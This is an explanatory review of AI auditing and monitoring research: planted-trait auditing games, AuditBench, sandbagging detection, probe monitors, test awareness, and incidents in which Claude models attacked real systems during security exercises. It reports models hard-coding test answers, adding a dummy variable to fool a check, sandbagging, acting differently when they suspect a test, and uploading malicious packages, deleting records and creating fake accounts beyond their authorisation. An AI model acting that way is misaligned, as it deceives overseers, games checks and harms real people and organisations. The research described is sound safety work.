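Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends such calculations to whole networks with random weights. The algorithm carries an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer, starting with bell curves and correcting for the most important deviations. To reach a typical error of ε in a network with n neurons per layer, the time needed grows as follows:

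sampling: n² / ε²

calculation from the weights: n / ε²

These formulas apply to networks with a fixed number of layers, and the advantage is certain only if the layers are wide enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy. But it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

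The advantage was even greater for rare events. A million samples will probably not include an event that happens once in 100 million runs. Using a similar number of operations, the algorithm could sometimes estimate such a probability to within 30%. This matters for safety because a model might behave well on every input its developers try and still do something dangerous in rare situations. The researchers hope that estimates from the weights could reveal such behaviour during training.

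The algorithm does not yet work on trained networks. When weights are random, deviations from the bell curves are mostly small and follow a predictable pattern. Training can make particular deviations much more important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. The researchers suggest updating this information after every training step, but expect this to be much harder than their work so far. The organisation is offering more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimation algorithms, according to the blogger jamesrahenry.

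## Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers can't yet prove much about a large language model, but they can test how well auditors find its problems. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, habit or piece of knowledge, and another group tries to discover it. The first group knows what was hidden, so it can score the result. In an audit of an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so if the auditors find nothing, the model may be fine or they may have missed something.

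Researchers call models with planted traits model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that stand in for humans in biology.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned a hidden objective, which was to write whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, whether or not this served the user. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training.

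Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it does not show that examining the model's internals was decisive, because the successful teams also had the training data.

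*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the game found some of their useful clues by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active inside the model. Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that conceals its secret when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

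People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate its ability.

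In one published example, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single model gives little evidence about which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a collection of 56 models. Each has one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and does not admit to it when asked. For each trait, the researchers trained four models in different ways.

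The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many text completions | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
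| Many replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. In a text completion, the target continues a plain text outside the chat format. In a prescribed opening, or prefill, the auditor writes the first few words of the target's reply and the target has to continue from there. For each of the three tools, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and passed all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three methods were no better than ordinary chat, so most of the benefit came from trying many different prompts.

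Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On average, these raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one of the four groups of models. The models in that group had learned their traits from documents describing them. In the other three groups, the tools made little difference to the success rate or slightly lowered it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

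### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools produced relevant evidence but still failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe several causes.

In two thirds of the runs in which the agent had a tool to request text completions itself, it never used the tool. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

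In other cases the agent did not see what the evidence meant. One target model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features closely related to this habit, for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model faked solutions.

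The success rates therefore measure a tool and an agent together, and they may underestimate how much information the tool extracts. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They also had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before the agent could use it.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

AuditBench does not measure false alarms, since every model in it has a secret. The UK AI Security Institute addressed this by including models without a secret in its own game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could be released with too few safeguards.

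A team of three or four auditors received five models. Two sandbagged, one on many tests and the other only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, though some had harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. Coin tosses would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the score alone doesn't prove that the auditors were worse than chance. But they were very confident in some of their wrong answers. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every innocent model, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the model that sandbagged on many tests.

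Giving more weight to evidence from Cedar's internals would have helped the auditors somewhat. The probes indicated deception on many tests, while the transcripts looked like those of a weaker model working at full ability. But the probes also reacted to harmless verbal habits, and the auditors had no good way to calibrate them or check their results. They relied mainly on the transcripts and prompts instead, which misled them.

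In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test greatly improved its performance, which exposed it. The auditors also cleared one innocent model but became less suspicious of the second sandbagger, which they had caught before. Their final score was two out of five.

Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would also have brought out the second sandbagging model's full ability, but the auditors had not had time to try it on the hacking exercises. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved with training, so improvement does not prove sandbagging. The researchers therefore recommend the training mainly as a precaution, because it can remove sandbagging even when nobody can tell whether it was present.

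After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes built specifically to detect sandbagging. These showed promise, but the researchers already knew the answers. The study had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate detection rates reliably.

### White-box and black-box tools compared

An auditor can uncover a model's secret from text alone if the model doesn't try to hide what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each of these models and two that were not trained to sabotage. Using these transcripts, a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

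The agent's reports singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the agent lost this information when it summarised thousands of them. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Black-box tools have also done well when models do conceal something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and a third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. Prefills worked best in all three cases. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped consistently, but less. In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the model denied knowing the user's gender while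 its internals contained strong signs of "female".

In AuditBench, white-box tools sometimes helped the agent find a trait that ordinary chat seldom revealed. In one group of models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, compared with 8 using sparse autoencoders and 14 using activation oracles. But two of the black-box tools each led to 15 successes. Another trait was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but having the target model write user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

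Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, partly explain when black-box tools work. They audited 163 models, each with one of three planted medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. The auditing agent could question each model and read its chain of thought. The agent's success correlated at 0.79 with how often the chain of thought mentioned the bias.

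In the same study, three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias: the J-lens, sparse autoencoders and steering towards honesty. But steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

In these games, black-box tools do better when the auditor can get the model to reveal the secret in its writing. White-box tools are most useful when the text is misleading, as with Cedar, or when the auditor needs an idea of where to look. Some black-box methods, such as prefills and text completions, require more than ordinary chat access, and many companies do not offer that access to outsiders.

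### Do planted traits resemble real ones?

All these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually by finetuning them on material about a single trait. Such training may leave traces that a trait acquired in ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how obvious these traces can be. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a finetuned model and the original it came from, and calculated for each of the first five tokens:

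trace = average of (activations in the finetuned model − activations in the original)

When the researchers translated the trace into words, 20 to 80% of the top words were relevant to the finetuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted trait. For a model trained to love cats, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the trace to a model's activations made the model write text much like its training material. One model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

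An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the finetuning in 91% of 33 models, with only five prompts per model. The best agent without the information managed 39% with 50 prompts. This is by far the largest advantage for a white-box method in any of these studies, though it may reflect the finetuning more than the method.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking on every input. When they removed the trace to test this, all three models they examined did worse on their finetuning texts, and two did better on ordinary text. Broad training, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left few traces or none.

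They recommend mixing unrelated texts into the finetuning data. Even one unrelated text for every ten about the trait made the traces much weaker, though some models then learned the trait less well. Cywiński and colleagues had followed similar advice for two of their three kinds of model, adding ten times as much unrelated material. Their white-box tools still helped, which is some evidence that the tools did not depend entirely on such traces.

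### Replies to the realism objection

Mixing unrelated data into training is a less reliable way to make a planted trait hard to find than it first seemed. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless traits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing made the trait clearly harder for activation oracles to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

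The training method mattered a great deal, but the ranking of methods changed with the trait, the model and the interpretability tool. The most consistent finding was that the most realistic method, in which the researchers worked the trait into one stage of the model's original training, usually produced models that were among the hardest to read. This supports the objection, since it suggests that success on ordinary model organisms overstates how well the tools would work on real traits.

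Most of the strongest results also required comparing the model with a version that lacked the trait. For a real trait, such a version may not exist. Minder and colleagues could still read the traces in a more realistic comparison, between a finetuned chat model and the model as it was before chat training. Developers keep these earlier versions, but outside auditors may not have them.

Wang and colleagues found that training does not always leave clear traces. Their medical models had almost none, even when no unrelated data was mixed in, perhaps because the researchers trained them only to pick an answer and not on long texts about the bias. Mixing in chat data had the drawback of making the models' chains of thought easier to tell apart from the original model's.

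Planting a trait can also make a model unrealistically hard to audit. Some models in an earlier collection had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to buy a car. They gave no reason when an auditor asked for one, which put black-box methods at a disadvantage. In another collection, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a model organism still converses, reasons and answers general questions much like the original model. Their evidence is only correlational, and they warn that researchers could optimise for these checks without making the models more realistic.

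AuditBench answers part of the objection by varying how its models were trained, but they were still narrowly finetuned. If narrow finetuning made them easier to read from the inside, the modest results of its white-box tools are even more discouraging. This argument is limited because those tools did not compare each finetuned model with the original, the comparison in which Minder and colleagues found the clearest traces.

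The most direct reply would be to test the tools on traits that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the study in which interpretability tools did not help an agent explain a model's natural behaviour, says it is unclear whether success on planted traits carries over. There is some encouraging evidence for automated auditing in general. Anthropic reports that its conversational agent, which had found 7 of 10 planted traits, also found unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". But nobody can calculate the agent's success rate on Claude 4, because there is no full list of the traits it should have found.

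## Monitoring and investigating deployed models

Audits before release will always miss something, so AI companies also monitor models in use and investigate when one does harm. Many monitors are language models that read a transcript, which may include the chain of thought, and flag anything suspicious.

This kind of monitor has to rely on what the model writes and does, because nobody can search a model's weights for a harmful intention the way a programmer can search ordinary code for a malicious instruction. This opacity is a security problem because the monitor may miss the danger if the model leaves out its reason for an action or gives a misleading one.

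### What models leave out of their reasoning

Anthropic described a small example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on how it tested the model. The model had used macros in a task that apparently ruled them out, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" and set it to "True". The variable did nothing except, presumably, mislead an automatic check. None of this appeared in the chain of thought, but a tool that translates activations into sentences produced a description of an attempt to hide the intent from such checks. Such tools can produce false descriptions, but the code supports this one.

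Models also often attack without writing anything about the harm they might do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) let several models continue a cyberattack in a simulated environment, then read the models' full chains of thought. Depending on the model, 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The text alone can't show whether the models in the other runs considered the harm without writing it down or never considered it.

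Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for suspicious-looking thoughts, it may learn to write cleaner thoughts without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for several such accidents. Intentional misbehaviour may then look like an honest mistake. Later models could also partly inherit the habit of writing cleaner thoughts if developers use the affected chains of thought to start their training. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it assessed the risks of its models.

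### Probes as a first filter

A monitor that reads activations does not depend on what the model writes. The simplest such monitor is a probe, which adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. A probe that reads 5,000 activations needs about 5,000 extra multiplications per token, while the model itself needs billions.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 test, ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar jailbreaks. When the company later developed probes for its Gemini models, those trained on short texts often failed on long conversations, and fixing this took both new designs and more varied training data. Anthropic also uses probes to screen for misuse and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing power. In January 2026 it reported that its new system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a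 full classifier that checks every exchange, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It then flags about 100,000 conversations, of which only 95 are harmful. A second stage has to sort these out:

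| Conversations | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Also flagged by a second stage with 1% false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Also flagged by a second stage with 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second stage in the example also catches 95% of the harmful conversations it sees. It can be a large, slow model because it only has to read one conversation in a hundred. With a 1% false alarm rate, it flags about 1,090 conversations, few enough for people to read. But if the service blocks flagged conversations automatically, 11 of every 12 users it blocks will have done nothing wrong.

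The figures are calculated as if the two stages made unrelated mistakes. In practice, both stages may mistake a lesson on computer security for a crime, so the second stage will probably remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. It also cannot recover the five harmful conversations that the probe missed.

Anthropic used a similar arrangement in 2026 to search its records for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems. The first stage searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, including one that an earlier, much smaller search had missed.

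People who set out to evade monitors can sometimes defeat them, whether the monitors read text or activations.

### Models that recognise tests

Before a release, developers use a model's internals mostly to find out whether its good behaviour depends on awareness that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misaligned behaviour appeared only after researchers weakened this awareness. They could not have discovered this from the transcripts alone.

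Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that the readouts connected this to a specific choice it made. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the published figures:

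| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The same post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It could do so in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Claude Opus 5.5 may have refrained from attacks partly because it suspected a test of its alignment, which would make it look safer than it is. But a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also do things it would avoid in reality, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

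*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simple experiment that gives a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being evaluated. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison uses one artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, the experiment measured an effect on behaviour, which the scores from the model's internals do not.

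Models' ability to recognize tests also interferes with research. The UK institute left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main experiments because the model too often identified them as simulations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

### Four break-ins during security tests

The best evidence on how much a model's internals help an investigation comes from the four incidents that Anthropic's search found. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve secret information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

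| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems near its original target | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
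| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside party's machine after failing to abort an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30, before it had found the fourth case. The account treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September, writing that it should have been more cautious about inferring the models' beliefs from what the models said.

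### Which monitors would have caught them

The company also ran several of its monitors on the records of three incidents. None of these monitors had been active during the exercises.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it happens: share blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
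| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | about 1% of actions flagged | incident flagged | about 50% of actions flagged |

The cyber classifiers would have ended every session almost immediately, because they reacted to the hacking exercise's instructions. They also flagged many turns before the models reached the public internet. They detect hacking, which is useful against criminals, but they can't distinguish an authorised exercise from one that has gone wrong, so Anthropic leaves them off in such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the misuse classifiers also still block some harmless requests in ordinary use.

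The offline monitor is a language model that looks for sabotage and recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitored model's chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case, though. The monitor flagged the research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm it had caused. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought would have covered both cases, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

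### What transcripts and replays established

The records of the models' actions established what happened. Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and published its package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software.

To find out why, the researchers used methods that need control over the model's input but no access to its activations. They asked separate copies of Mythos 5 to judge each result from the incident without its context. The copies took 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the model had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, and the copies had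 not. But the model also explained away strong evidence, for example by treating the security companies' scanners as actors in the exercise.

The researchers learned more from replays, in which they returned to a point just before a decision, edited the transcript and let the model continue. In one replay, they added signs that the system was real. The model then noted that the internet might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

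Another replay tested whether the model was simply continuing what it had started. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when placed immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of the model's turns came in between.

The other models had different problems. Opus 4.7 openly described its target as real, and signs that the target was real did not change its behavior. A notice that access was not permitted reduced its actions against the target from about 69% of runs to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. This supports the view that it had carelessly assumed it had permission. The research model decided to stop, which looked reassuring in the transcript, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

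From this evidence Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Neither conclusion depends on the models' internals.

### What the internals added

Transcripts and replays do not show whether Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation. The researchers tried to find out using the template lens, which scores single words, and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes sentences.

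The lens showed slightly more uncertainty than the text expressed. Words such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment. For instance, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the autoencoder described a real one.

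The 19% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the autoencoder gives such descriptions when a model really is in a simulation. A description of a "real" payment page might also refer to how the page looks rather than to what the model believes about it. This ambiguity remains even though the researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text contained the word "real" or questioned the simulation.

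They also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. Descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" appeared repeatedly for 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

For the research model, the researchers found similar signs in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but then continued with its task. In comparison, they found no reliable signs in answers where it decided to stop. The comparison is weaker than it seems if it used only the 15 other answers to the same question, because at a rate of 10 in 210, one would expect fewer than one case among 15.

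Anthropic says the results for Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest hidden doubts. Of all its methods, it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the reasoning had misled both the offline monitor and the company's first account. The answers were also unreliable, since Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Changing the model's situation and observing what it did was the most useful check on what it wrote in this investigation.

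### The British inquiry

A fifth incident, which Anthropic assessed separately, led to an independent inquiry. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to the maintainer of a software project and created several fake accounts to press for its approval.

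Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this case using the model's reasoning text, direct questions and replays. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5, when asked, acknowledged more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Even after the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

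The researchers also found bad arguments in the text of Mythos 5's reasoning. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md. People who program with Claude's help have such files too, so the file isn't evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Researchers can therefore show that reasoning is biased by checking its logic, without knowing the activations behind it.

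Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing this would require detailed information about how the companies trained the models.

These replays were simulations, so a model that said it was in a simulation was right. The researchers still recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour in such cases as important evidence, because some models also claim to be in a simulation when they are in real use. A reliable method for reading beliefs from activations could show whether such a claim is a sincere mistake or an excuse.

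### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on having, within five to ten years, a reliable "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He argued that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way of finding out.

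The incidents suggest that Anthropic was still far from this goal in 2026. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Better tools for reading activations might not have helped, because the company had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality and simulation. A lens or probe only reads the activations that a particular input produces. To find a tendency that appears only in unusual situations, researchers must create such a situation or predict the behaviour from the weights, which they cannot yet do for large models.

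Most of Anthropic's response concerned other kinds of protection. It added the missing type of exercise to its tests, improved its monitors, better isolated its test environments and expanded its alignment training. It also cited the difficulty of testing models reliably as one reason to pace development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research can catch up.

In 2025, Amodei called AI progress unstoppable and proposed gaining time mainly through controls on chip exports to China. He thought that a lead of even one or two years might determine whether a working "MRI for AI" arrived in time. His longer-term bet that one would exist within five to ten years can't be settled before 2030.

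## Whether explanations help people trust AI correctly

Specialists such as auditors and incident investigators can run another test when an explanation looks doubtful, but most people who depend on AI can't. A doctor may have a few minutes to decide whether to accept a suggested diagnosis, and a bank customer may only want to know why a model rated them a poor risk. Researchers have tested part of the common expectation that explanations help in both situations, and the results of these experiments, which involved thousands of participants, are mostly disappointing.

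### Trust and appropriate reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, a distinction it takes from research on how people use machines. People can follow advice from a model they distrust, or ignore advice from one they say they trust. More trust or reliance is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Researchers therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when it is not.

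To measure this, researchers use questions with known answers and count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose an explanation simply makes people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
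| With explanation | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |

In this invented example, the explanation affects people in the same way whether or not the AI is accurate, so it seems to help when the AI is accurate and to do harm when it is not. In an experiment with a very accurate AI, people can therefore seem to be using better judgement when the explanation has only persuaded them.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from a language model, in some cases with the model's reasoning text or a summary of it. A participant who accepted every answer would therefore get only half the questions right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design in which participants see the AI's prediction before its explanation, so that researchers can measure what the explanation adds.

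### A visible formula for apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model more wisely if they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

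In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on typical apartments.

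The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results.

In the third experiment, the researchers also measured how far the model changed people's minds:

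weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the simple visible formula and the hidden eight-feature one.

This time, people who saw the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. They had estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, so they may already have noticed the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. Such notes are hard to use more widely because somebody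 has to recognise the unusual case first.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) noticed that in those studies the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. When the AI alone does better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their results.

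Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants earned a little for every correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI. Some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

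People with AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their performance further. On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% of the time with highlights supporting the AI's recommended answer. On both beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

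These effects can cancel out in a person's total score. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI judged 42 correctly and 8 incorrectly. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more correct judgement and one more incorrect one, their score stays the same, but they miss one more of the AI's 8 errors.

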